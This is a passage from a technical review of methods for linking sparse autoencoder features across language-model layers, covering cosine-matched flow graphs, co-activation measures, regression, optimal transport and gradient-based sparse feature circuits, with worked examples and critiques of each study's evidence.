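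This comparison supports cosine matching over permutations for one pair of layers, but explained variance is a weak measure of whether matched features have the same meaning, as it was for SAE Match.

### The particle-physics graph

Laptev and colleagues trace features across many layers by chaining links between neighbouring layers instead of comparing distant layers directly. Their main example starts from feature 14548 in the residual stream after layer 24, which Neuronpedia describes as responding to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. They left out MLP features with a score below 0.25. The table shows some of the ancestors of feature 14548.

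| Layer | Residual-stream feature | MLP predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships | Punctuation, especially quotation marks |
| 1 | Metaphors and scientific terms for variables | Astronomical phenomena |
| 4 | Particle physics and interactions | – |
| 6 | Dark matter detection and experiments | – |
| 7 | Measurements in particle physics | Datasets and classification in statistics or machine learning |
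| 16 | Measurements from particle-physics experiments | – |
| 17 | Gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces | Gauge theories and other theoretical physics |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model | Theoretical physics and particle interactions |

At layer 7, the feature's MLP predecessor scores 0.82 and its residual predecessor, the dark matter feature, scores 0.30. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP block added the theme of measurement to an existing physics feature, and they classify the result as processed. Between layers 7 and 17, the residual scores are high and the MLP scores are low, which suggests that the feature carried over. At layer 17, the MLP score is 0.79 and the residual score is 0.48. The researchers infer that the MLP block added theoretical content, and the descriptions after that layer concern the Standard Model more than data.

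The scores fit this interpretation better at layer 17 than at layer 7. The square of a cosine similarity is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At layer 7, 67% of the new feature's squared length lies along the MLP predecessor and 9% along the dark matter feature. Under the paper's scheme, a high MLP score and a low residual score suggest a newborn feature. At layer 17 the shares are 62% and 23%, which makes "processed" more plausible. The case for continuity at layer 7 rests mainly on the descriptions, which conflict with the scores. The dark matter feature is closer in subject to the new feature, but its vector is much less similar than that of the feature about datasets.

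The early part of the graph is even less convincing. Because a search for the best match always returns something, every graph runs back to layer 0, even if the model has no such concept there. The physics graph ends at a feature about family relationships. In some of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut a graph wherever the residual score falls below 0.5. That rule would cut this graph at layer 17 and remove all the earlier ancestors.

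A second example has the same weakness. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy reported in 2024 that strongly steering a layer-12 feature for mentions of London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. In the flow graph for that feature, the features in the early layers relate to fashion, and Laptev and colleagues suggest that the London feature inherited this meaning. The explanation is appealing, but they found it after the behaviour was known and didn't test it, for instance by removing the fashion features and steering again.

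### Are linked features active together?

Cosine similarity compares weights, so Laptev and colleagues checked whether linked features are also active at the same time. They took 250 random samples from each of four datasets: general web text, short children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. In each sample they picked five random tokens. For every active residual-stream feature at every layer, they recorded which of its three predecessors were active on the same token. That gives seven combinations, such as "From RES" (only the residual predecessor) or "From RES & MLP". An eighth group, "From nowhere", covers cases with no active predecessor.

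"From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features activate sporadically, or that the matching was wrong. Either way, cosine matching often failed to find an active source for an active feature. This group differs from the "unexplained" row in the table of scores, because a feature can be "from nowhere" even when it has a predecessor with a nearly identical decoder vector. The predecessor may be inactive on the token in question, perhaps because its activation fell just short of the threshold.

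They compared the scores of every pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other, and counted how often the p-value was below 0.001. Between "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT", the attention scores differed by this standard in 100% of the tests, as the method predicts. But the residual scores also differed in 67% of them, even though the residual predecessor was inactive in both groups. The tests show that scores and joint activation are related, but they don't measure how accurately a score predicts which predecessor will be active on a given token.

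A similarity score can't perfectly predict a feature's group, because the score depends only on the weights, while the group changes with the context. Features that appeared in "From ATT" had a 45% probability of also appearing in "From RES & ATT". Laptev and colleagues conclude that each feature needs an estimate of its most probable groups. A label such as "newborn" therefore summarizes, at best, how a feature usually arises.

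The mix of groups also changed with depth. The shares of "From nowhere" and "From RES" varied a good deal in layers 0 to 5, while the mix was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. After layer 18, "From MLP" became less common and "From RES" more common, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features.

Groups involving attention were rare in Gemma, probably because of the SAEs. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own SAEs for the attention output, and when they repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, attention predecessors were common. In an appendix, they concede that their attention SAEs may not have been trained well enough and say they expect the Llama results to be more accurate, although the main text suggests that attention groups are rare in both models. If the SAEs are the cause, some of Gemma's "From nowhere" cases may be features whose attention source the attention SAEs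 missed.

The rest of the Llama results were similar. The groups again changed in three stages, at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, though the scores separated the groups slightly less well. Laptev and colleagues did not build flow graphs or run steering experiments for Llama, so the replication covers only joint activation.

### Switching off the predecessors

The deactivation experiment tests whether a feature depends on its predecessors. Laptev and colleagues used 35 web texts, five random tokens from each, and layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. At each layer and token they sampled up to 25 active features, for a total of 13,106. They then changed the strength of the predecessors on that token alone:

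$$h \leftarrow h + (r-1)\sum_i a_i\,d_i ,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the predecessors' site, $a_i$ is a predecessor's activation and $d_i$ its decoder vector. Setting $r=0$ subtracts the predecessors' contributions entirely, and $r=0.5$ subtracts half. The success rate is the share of features that turned off, out of those that had an active predecessor. A second measure, the activation change, is $1-z_{new}/z_{old}$, where $z$ is the activation of the later feature. It equals 1 if the feature turned off.

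They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor at each source:

| Method | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Permutation | The partner found by one-to-one matching |
| Top-1 | The feature with the highest cosine similarity |
| Top-5 | The five features with the highest similarity |
| Random | One of those five, chosen at random |

Choosing a predecessor at random made deactivation much less successful than choosing the top-1 match. For MLP and attention predecessors, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the best one. The two methods differed mainly when a residual predecessor was active together with another predecessor. Laptev and colleagues give the success rates as plots and don't discuss how permutations performed.

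The random baseline is demanding in some respects, since all five candidates have similar directions to the target, and the best match still did better than the others. But the four success rates aren't strictly comparable, because each rate covers only the features for which that method found an active predecessor, and top-5 finds many more of these than the other methods. The experiment also has no control that removes an unrelated feature with an equally large contribution, which would show how often features turn off only because the activation vector has changed.

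Removing one predecessor had less effect when a feature had several active predecessors than when it had only one. For example, removing the residual predecessor from a "From RES & MLP" feature was about as likely to switch off the MLP predecessor as the feature itself. In most cases, a feature turned off only after all its predecessors were removed.

They also varied $r$ and found that the activation change grew nonlinearly as they weakened the predecessors. They attribute this to other causal pathways that still carry the information. But JumpReLU features would behave this way even without other pathways, because their activation drops straight to zero at the threshold.

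### How causal are the links?

Laptev and colleagues call the method a "causal, cross-layer interpretability framework" in the abstract of the version published at ICML 2025. The method derives its links from decoder weights, without any intervention. The causal evidence comes from the deactivation experiment, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the predecessor feature is.

For an MLP predecessor, the experiment adds little to what the weights already show. The MLP output is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream, so removing an MLP feature can't change any other block's output before the later feature is computed. The removal therefore subtracts exactly the feature's direct contribution from the later feature's pre-activation. The experiment does show that decoder similarity is a good proxy for the virtual weight, and that these contributions are often large enough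 to matter. Removing a residual predecessor is more informative because it can change the outputs of the blocks in between.

Some features stay active even after the removal of all their predecessors. Laptev and colleagues report that this outcome was in many cases as common as successful deactivation, and they take it as a sign of causal dependencies that their method misses. Many features with low similarity might each contribute a little to keeping such a feature active, or the missing contribution might lie in the reconstruction error, which no feature represents. Attention can also bring in information from other tokens, which the experiment left unchanged. The experiment also skipped the "From nowhere" features, so the success rate leaves out the cases in which matching had already failed.

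Another result suggests some noise in the measurements. After removing an MLP predecessor, Laptev and colleagues sometimes found a newly active attention predecessor in the same layer. They note that this is unexpected, because attention runs before the MLP. The intervention therefore can't have caused it. They say such cases were uncommon.

The evidence therefore supports calling many individual links "causal" on the tokens where they have been tested, but not a flow graph as a whole. The deactivation experiment covers single steps at three layers, and no experiment removed the layer-7 MLP feature in the physics graph to see whether the layer-24 feature changed. A graph also doesn't list everything that a feature depends on. A later ablation study, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), found many strong links with low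 cosine similarity.

### Steering with a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs to choose features for steering, which means strengthening or weakening features to change a model's output. To suppress scientific concepts, they started with ten features related to physics, built their flow graphs and kept the ancestors whose descriptions fitted the theme. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated each continuation from 0 to 5 for coherence and presence of the theme. The total score was (1 − theme) × coherence, presumably with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

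Steering with features from the graph worked better than steering with the original ten alone. It worked best when applied at every layer up to a chosen one, which also made the result depend less on the exact strength of the intervention. The paper's explanation is that many small changes disturb the activations less than one large change does.

They then tried to promote four themes (anger, mental health, weddings and religion), each starting from a single layer-12 feature. Here they steered later layers more weakly. In one scheme the strength at layer $l$ was $s\,e^{-0.05\,l}$, so layer 10 received about 61% of the starting strength $s$ and layer 25 about 29%. Steering several layers usually made the theme stronger, but it could make the text less coherent.

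For a fifth theme, research methodology, none of the ten original features was at layer 5, yet steering the layer-5 features from the graph gave the best result of any layer. This suggests that flow graphs can find useful features that a search by description had missed. However, Laptev and colleagues say they didn't tune the settings properly and that a different conclusion is possible.

These experiments can't separate the benefit of the links from the benefit of steering more features at more layers. People also selected the features by their descriptions, so the graph was only part of the procedure. A useful control would be to add the original feature's decoder vector at the same layers, in place of the matched features' vectors. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a layer-28 feature in Gemma 2 9B.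 The most similar features in neighbouring layers had high cosine similarities to it, and both their similarity and their steering effect tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. But adding the layer-28 feature's decoder vector at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, so for this feature at least, steering at an earlier layer didn't require a matched feature there.

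## Linking features that activate together

Cosine matching uses no text, so it can link two features that are never active on the same token. The alternative is to run text through the model and record which features are active together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (October 2024), using Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and 10 million tokens of varied text. They compared each of the 24,576 features at one layer with every feature at the next, or about 6.6 billion pairs across the 11 steps between layers. They also tried comparing decoder vectors, but stopped after unpromising early results. A few months later, Laptev and colleagues chose to compare decoder vectors instead of activations, partly because correlations need so much data.

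### Four measures of joint activation

The surname example from the start of this report is enough to define all four of the measures that Balcells and colleagues used. Feature A is at the earlier layer and feature B at the later one. In a million tokens, they are active as follows:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 7,200 | 2,800 |
| A inactive | 800 | 989,200 |

Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of tokens on which features A and B are active, $n_{AB}$ the number on which both are active, and $N$ the total number of tokens. The last column below replaces B with C, a feature for capitalised words that is active on 100,000 tokens, including 9,900 of the 10,000 on which A is active.

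| Measure | Definition | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the two activations, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard similarity | $n_{AB}/(n_A+n_B-n_{AB})$ | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency | $n_{AB}/n_A$ | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Necessity | $n_{AB}/n_B$ | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The correlations in the table treat each activation as 0 or 1, which gives

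$$\rho=\frac{N\,n_{AB}-n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}} .$$

Balcells and colleagues computed correlations from activation strengths. If A and B were only weakly active on the tokens they don't share, their correlation would be above 0.80. For the other three measures, they counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its highest activation in the data. Using the same activation level as the cut-off for every feature wouldn't work, because some features never reach a level that others exceed almost every time they are active.

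Despite their names, sufficiency and necessity are only frequencies. A's sufficiency for C is 0.99 whether or not A contributes to C's activation. The two measures are useful because comparing them shows which feature activates more often. Correlation and Jaccard similarity are low when one feature activates much more often than the other, but they don't show which one.

### Features that pass through, appear and disappear

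Balcells and colleagues say a feature passes through if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. A feature disappears if no feature at the next layer meets this threshold, and appears if none at the previous layer does. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, with the share rising to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that later layers use and then drop.

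One feature that does pass through responds to the word "panic". It has a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 from each layer to the next. The automatic descriptions vary much more than the activations, from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words about urgency or crisis. In other cases, a high correlation revealed a wrong description. GPT-3.5 had described one layer-0 feature as relating to a country or region, but its partner at layer 1 responds to the letters "ria", and inspection showed that the layer-0 feature does too.

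The share of features that disappear depends heavily on the 0.95 cut-off. Features A and B in the example have a correlation of 0.80, so they would count as one feature disappearing and another appearing. To choose the cut-off, a person looked at pairs with a given correlation, judged from the GPT-3.5 descriptions whether the two features meant the same thing, and moved the cut-off up or down accordingly. A bad description can make two copies of a feature look different, which would push the cut-off up and exaggerate the turnover. Bloom's SAEs may also contribute to the rise in later layers, because they reconstruct those layers less well.

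A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. In that case, the next layer's reconstruction error should still contain the feature's direction, and more of it when the feature is more active. Balcells and colleagues tested this by taking tokens on which a vanished feature was active and projecting the next layer's error onto the feature's decoder vector. They saw no sign that the projection grew with the feature's activation, and concluded that the features no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they split or merge.

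However, the check covers only the error, and the next SAE might rebuild the same direction from several broader features, which would leave the information in the stream but not in the error. A clean split is also unlikely to explain the features they plotted, because each had a necessity below 0.4 for every feature at the next layer. If a surname feature split into two narrower ones, each would be active only on surnames, so the surname feature's necessity for both would be close to 1. A merger into a much broader feature fits these low values better.

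### Logic gates and specialisation

Some later features look like combinations of two earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues searched for later features with exactly two earlier neighbours whose necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999.

| Pattern | Earlier features | Later feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND (necessity) | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonia, and people in legal matters | Estonia |
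| OR (sufficiency) | Organisations with "Life" in their name; terms such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |

In the Estonia example, both earlier features are active almost every time the later one is. An AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are. Suppose the Estonia feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and the two earlier features are active together on those tokens and on 4,000 others. Both necessities are 1, but an AND gate would wrongly predict that the Estonia feature is active on the other 4,000. In the "Life" example, high sufficiency doesn't rule out a third source for the later feature, which could then be active when neither earlier one is. Checking either pattern requires counting how often all three features are active together, which pairwise measures don't record.

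To find larger structures, Balcells and colleagues used community detection, which divides a network into groups with more links inside them than between them. Many of the groups are simple chains with one feature per layer. In others, a general feature is linked to narrower ones in later layers. For example, a layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a layer-4 feature in the same group responds mainly to evidence in court. In another group, a layer-5 feature responds to "special" in several contexts, and a layer-7 feature responds to "Special" in the title of a law-enforcement official. Both groups came from networks built on necessity. Necessity suits this pattern because a general feature is nearly always active when a narrower version of it is.

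Different algorithms, measures and cut-offs produce different groups, and some groups mix subjects, such as one that contains features for the names "Allen" and "Adams". Balcells and colleagues also say they have no theory of how the specialisation comes about. Their groups are best used to suggest where to look for specialisation.

### Rare features and shared causes

Most features are active so rarely that even 10 million tokens contain few joint activations of a given pair. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% in 10 million. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on so few cases may be spurious. For example, if two features were active only on the same four tokens, all in copies of one web page, their Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity would all be 1, even though the evidence came from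 a single passage.

Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million changed the correlations by 0.00019 on average. Most correlations are close to zero with either amount of data, so this small average change is weak evidence that the few strong links, which are the ones people use, are stable.

Links can also be missed when features are rarely active. In a comparison of two kinds of SAE, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats a feature as new if its highest Jaccard similarity with any feature in the other dictionary is below 0.1. As a control, the paper replaces the tokens on which each feature is active with random sets of the same size. These random sets routinely scored below 0.1 too, so rarity accounted for part of the apparent novelty. Layer-to-layer studies could use the same control to measure the score a feature of a given rarity would get by chance.

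More data doesn't remove links that come from a shared cause. Suppose another feature at A's layer, D, responds to people's names and is active on most of the same tokens as A. If B depends on D but not on A, A and B will still be highly correlated however large the sample, even though removing A would leave B unchanged.

### How well correlation predicts the effect of ablation

Balcells and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix. For each measure, they divided the scores into ten equal ranges, such as correlations from 0.1 to 0.2, and sampled ten pairs from each range at each of the 11 steps between layers. This gave 110 pairs per range and 1,100 per measure. For each pair, they set the earlier feature to zero, added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that the error couldn't affect the result, ran the next layer, and recorded the average change in the later feature.

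The average effect of ablation grew with the score for all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues call the measures "at least weak indicators" of causal effect. They present the results as box plots and give no coefficient for how closely the scores and effects agree, so the test doesn't establish how often a pair of features with a correlation of, say, 0.9 is causally linked.

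The test is noisy for two reasons. It measures the effect as an absolute change in activation, and some features reach much higher activations than others, so the same change can be large for one feature and trivial for another. Redundancy also hides real causes. For example, removing one input of an OR gate has no effect on tokens where the other input is active.

A later comparison outside language models does not give stronger support. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 91% and 95% of the later-layer features that changed also had co-activation links at the same pair of layers, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods. But 89% to 95% of all features in the later layer's dictionary had such links,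 so a random selection would have overlapped about as much. The two analyses also had no earlier-layer features in common, so no link was tested by both methods.

### Fitting all the earlier features at once

One way to deal with shared causes is to predict a later feature from all the earlier ones together. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do this with a method called CircuitLasso. Let $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the activations of all features at an earlier and a later site, with one column per observation. The method looks for a matrix of link strengths $A$ that minimises

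$$\lVert Z_j-A^{\top}Z_i\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second pushes weak links to exactly zero. In the example with D, a correlation would link both A and D to B. The regression can predict B from D alone, so A needs no weight.

This works only if the real cause is among the features in the regression. If B depends on something in the reconstruction error, or on an earlier token that attention reads, the regression can wrongly link A to B. When two earlier features are almost always active together, the penalty may also arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a "dependency skeleton", a map of the strongest linear dependencies among the features included, and don't claim to recover the causal effect of each link.

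The best evidence for CircuitLasso's accuracy comes from a benchmark with known circuits, which link model components rather than SAE features. Across 16 synthetic cases and one real language task, CircuitLasso recovered these links about as accurately as leading gradient-based methods, in much less time. The correct links between SAE features are unknown, so for these Yin and colleagues offer a qualitative case study and a test of whether the links help to improve a classifier on new kinds of data.

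### Links within a single prompt

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use far less text. They run one prompt through Gemma 2 2B, such as three examples of countries and their capitals followed by an incomplete sentence about China. They keep the features that are among the five strongest at any token, and link two features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9. They then discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text. The connected groups that remain are components, such as one for China and another for capital cities.

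With so few tokens, two features can easily have a correlation above 0.9. If "China" occurs once and two features are active only on that token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly they activate and whatever they represent. The links therefore mostly connect features that are active on the same tokens.

Deng and colleagues test whole components rather than single links. They switch off one component, strengthen another, and count how often the model gives the expected answer. For example, replacing the China component with the Nigeria one should change the answer from Beijing to Abuja. They use prompts worded differently from the text the components came from, so the components have to work outside that text.

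| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries and translation are strong, and they show that the components contain features that affect the answer. But Deng and colleagues chose the components partly by how ablating them changed the output, not by joint activation alone. The experiment also changes features at many layers at once, so it would succeed even if the features in a component didn't influence one another, as long as enough of them influenced the output.

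### Comparing the contexts in which features are active

All of these methods require two features to be active on the same tokens. Cao and colleagues relax this requirement in their semantic optimal transport method, which can also match features that are active on different tokens in similar contexts. It has four steps:

1. For each feature, find the 500 tokens on which it is most active, and give each token a weight proportional to the activation, so that the weights add up to 1.
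2. Represent every token by the model's activation vector at the later of the two layers, including the tokens chosen for the earlier feature. Both features then become weighted clouds of points in the same space.
3. Average each cloud, and keep the 25 earlier features whose averages are closest to that of the later feature.
4. Among those 25, choose the feature with the smallest Wasserstein distance, which is the least total cost of moving the weight of one cloud onto the other.

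Formally, if $w_p$ and $v_q$ are the weights of the two features' tokens and $C_{pq}$ is the distance between tokens $p$ and $q$, the distance between the features is

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,C_{pq},\qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq}=w_p,\quad \sum_p \pi_{pq}=v_q .$$

Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.75 on "Curie" and 0.25 on "Darwin", and another has 0.5 on "Curie" and 0.5 on "Newton". Suppose also that the vectors for "Curie" and "Newton" are 4 apart, "Curie" and "Darwin" 3 apart, and "Darwin" and "Newton" 1 apart. The best plan minimizes the total of each weight moved multiplied by the distance it moves. It leaves 0.5 on "Curie", moves 0.25 from "Curie" to "Newton" (0.25 × 4 = 1), and moves 0.25 from "Darwin" to "Newton" (0.25 × 1 = 0.25), for a total of 1.25. Jaccard similarity would not reflect that "Darwin" and "Newton" appear in similar contexts.

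Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change its weights, so there is no need to correct for activations growing with depth. Cao and colleagues also prove that the choice of match is stable if the best candidate is closer than the second-best by more than twice the error in the estimated distances. The proof covers only sampling error, so it can't establish that the nearest feature has the same meaning.

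They evaluated the method with the language-model judge from their retest of SAE Match. The table shows the share of matches that the judge rated as similar, both for this method and for a simpler version that compares only the average of each cloud.

| Model and SAE site | Layers | Optimal transport | Averages only | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 6 | 68.2% | 66.4% | 66.2% |
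| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 11 | 23.2% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 to 11 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 13 | 58.6% | 55.2% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 25 | 33.6% | 39.6% | 10.0% |

In GPT-2's residual stream, the method barely improves on decoder cosine between neighbouring layers. The large gains are on Gemma's MLP outputs, where comparing decoder vectors works poorly. Most of those gains don't depend on optimal transport, since the averages do nearly as well and sometimes better. Even using a single token per feature gave 37.6% for layers 12 and 13. Looking up both features' tokens at the same layer seems to matter more than the method of comparing the clouds.

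The judge may also favour this method because the feature descriptions come from the tokens that activate each feature, the same kind of evidence that the method uses for matching. The test with digit sums doesn't have this problem, but it covered only one layer. A match between two MLP features means that they respond to similar contexts, not that the earlier one contributes anything to the later one.

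### Data and computation

None of these methods needs a backward pass or an ablation to find its links, but their other costs differ widely.

| Method | Text | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | 10 million tokens | Running totals for 6.6 billion pairs; about 100 GB for all four measures |
| Yin and colleagues | Inputs for the task of interest | One regression per pair of layers, covering every possible link between their features |
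| Deng and colleagues | One prompt | Correlations among the strongest features only |
| Cao and colleagues | 128,000 tokens for GPT-2; 1.28 million for Gemma 2 2B | Distances between averages, then 25 transport problems per feature |

Balcells and colleagues kept running totals because storing every activation would have meant storing about 3 trillion numbers. Cao and colleagues can use much less text partly because they test only features that are active on at least 30 tokens. In their GPT-2 data, this excludes features active on fewer than about one token in 4,300, so their results don't cover the rare features for which joint activation is least reliable.

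Correlations can link features even when their vectors cannot be compared. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pairs features from two language models by how closely their activations correlate. The same approach could link attention SAEs to residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, whose decoder vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

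## Attribution on particular inputs: sparse feature circuits

Joint activation doesn't show whether one feature drives another or merely accompanies it. Gradients can help, because they measure how much a later quantity would change if an earlier feature changed slightly on a given prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to find the SAE features behind a chosen behaviour, such as matching a verb to its subject, and to link them in a graph, or circuit.

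"Sparse Feature Circuits" mainly studies Pythia-70M, which has six layers. It uses 19 SAEs trained for the paper, each with 32,768 features. One is for the embeddings, and each layer has three, for its attention output, MLP output and residual stream.

### The effect of a feature and its first-order estimate

The method starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). A metric $m$ measures the behaviour. Here it is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model runs on the clean input but with $a$ set to its value on the patch input:

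$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m(x_{clean}\mid a\leftarrow a_{patch})-m(x_{clean}).$$

This is a causal effect on the model's output, not on another feature. When there is no natural pair of inputs, Marks and colleagues instead set $a$ to zero to measure the effect of ablating it.

In these SAEs, about 1,900 features are active on an average token across the 19 sites, so measuring every effect exactly would take more than 11,000 model runs for a six-token sentence. Attribution patching, an earlier technique, estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each feature's gradient by its change in activation:

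$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{atp}(a)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_{clean}}(a_{patch}-a_{clean}).$$

The estimate needs only two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass. If a plural feature's activation is 0 on "teacher" and 5 on "teachers", and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 = 2. A feature with the same activation on both inputs always scores zero, even if the model needs it to choose a verb, so the scores depend on which two inputs are compared.

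### A case where the gradient is zero

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean value and the patch value. Suppose feature A has activation $a = 6$, and a later neuron with activation $\max(0,\,2-a)$ is active only when A is weak. Each unit of the neuron's activation lowers $m$ by 1. At $a=6$ the neuron is off, and a small change in A leaves it off, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect. But setting A to zero raises the neuron's activation to 2, which lowers $m$ by 2.

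Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{ig}(a)=(a_{patch}-a_{clean})\,\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\frac kN a_{clean}+\left(1-\frac kN\right)a_{patch}} .$$

The formula printed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* omits the division by $N$. Marks and colleagues use $N=10$. In the example, the points are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 5.4. The gradient is 1 at the four points below 2 and 0 at the other six, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is $0.4\times(-6)=-2.4$. With 100 points, the estimate would be −2.04, close to the true value of −2.

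With enough points, integrated gradients gives the exact effect of changing one feature, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. If several features move along the path together, their scores add up to the joint effect, but each score can differ from the effect of changing that feature alone. The method also takes more compute. Features that depend on one another need separate passes, so the extra compute grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model.

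### From scores to a graph

Marks and colleagues build the graph in four steps:

1. At every site, write the activation as the sum of its SAE features, a bias and the reconstruction error. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change, but each feature now has its own gradient.
2. Score every feature and every reconstruction error with integrated gradients. These are the nodes of the graph.
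3. Average the scores over the examples and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes and discard the weak ones in the same way.

When the examples follow a template, the graph has separate nodes for a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb. For ordinary text, Marks and colleagues first add up a feature's scores over all token positions, so it appears in the graph once.

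The score of an edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ estimates how much of $u$'s effect on the metric passes through $d$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{patch}-u_{clean}).$$

If $u$ falls by 6 and $\partial d/\partial u$ is 0.5, then $d$ should fall by 3. If $\partial m/\partial d$ is 0.4, the edge scores −1.2. If $d$ has little effect on the metric, an edge can therefore score near zero even though $u$ strongly affects $d$.

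Edges between residual-stream features in neighbouring layers need a correction, because an upstream feature $u$ can affect a downstream feature $d$ both directly and through the attention and MLP features in between. Suppose the total slope from $u$ to $d$ is 0.8, and $u$ raises an MLP feature with a slope of 0.5, which raises $d$ with a slope of 0.6. That route accounts for $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, so the direct edge gets the remaining 0.5. Without the subtraction, the graph would include this indirect effect twice.

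The edge formula uses gradients only at the clean input, so integrated gradients improves the node scores but not the edge scores. If a feature is inactive on the clean input, its activation has zero gradient there, so the formula gives it no incoming edges, even if the feature becomes active on the patch input and matters for the output.

The reconstruction errors stay in the graph because they account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations and later layers use it, so leaving them out would change the model under study. Including them also shows how much of a behaviour passes through activity that no feature represents. Marks and colleagues hold each error fixed when calculating gradients. Otherwise, any increase in a feature's activation would produce an equal and opposite change in the error, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

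### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four sentence structures:

| Structure | Example of a clean input | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

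Their main score is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they replace every node outside the circuit with its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every node set to its average. If the metric is 4 for $M$, 1 for $\varnothing$ and 2.5 for $C$, faithfulness is 0.5. Completeness is the faithfulness of the rest of the model when the circuit is removed. A score near 0 means the circuit left out little that matters.

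On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. These scores cover only layer 2 onward, because features in the earliest layers often respond to specific words that don't recur in the test sentences.

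Comparing error nodes with single neurons is unfair because an error node is a whole vector, so Marks and colleagues also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the MLP and attention errors did moderate damage, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same for an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the residual-stream errors destroyed performance.

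Marks and colleagues interpreted every feature in an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause. Attention moves the number information to the end of the clause, where later features promote the matching verb form. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one. But the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, far below the headline result, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

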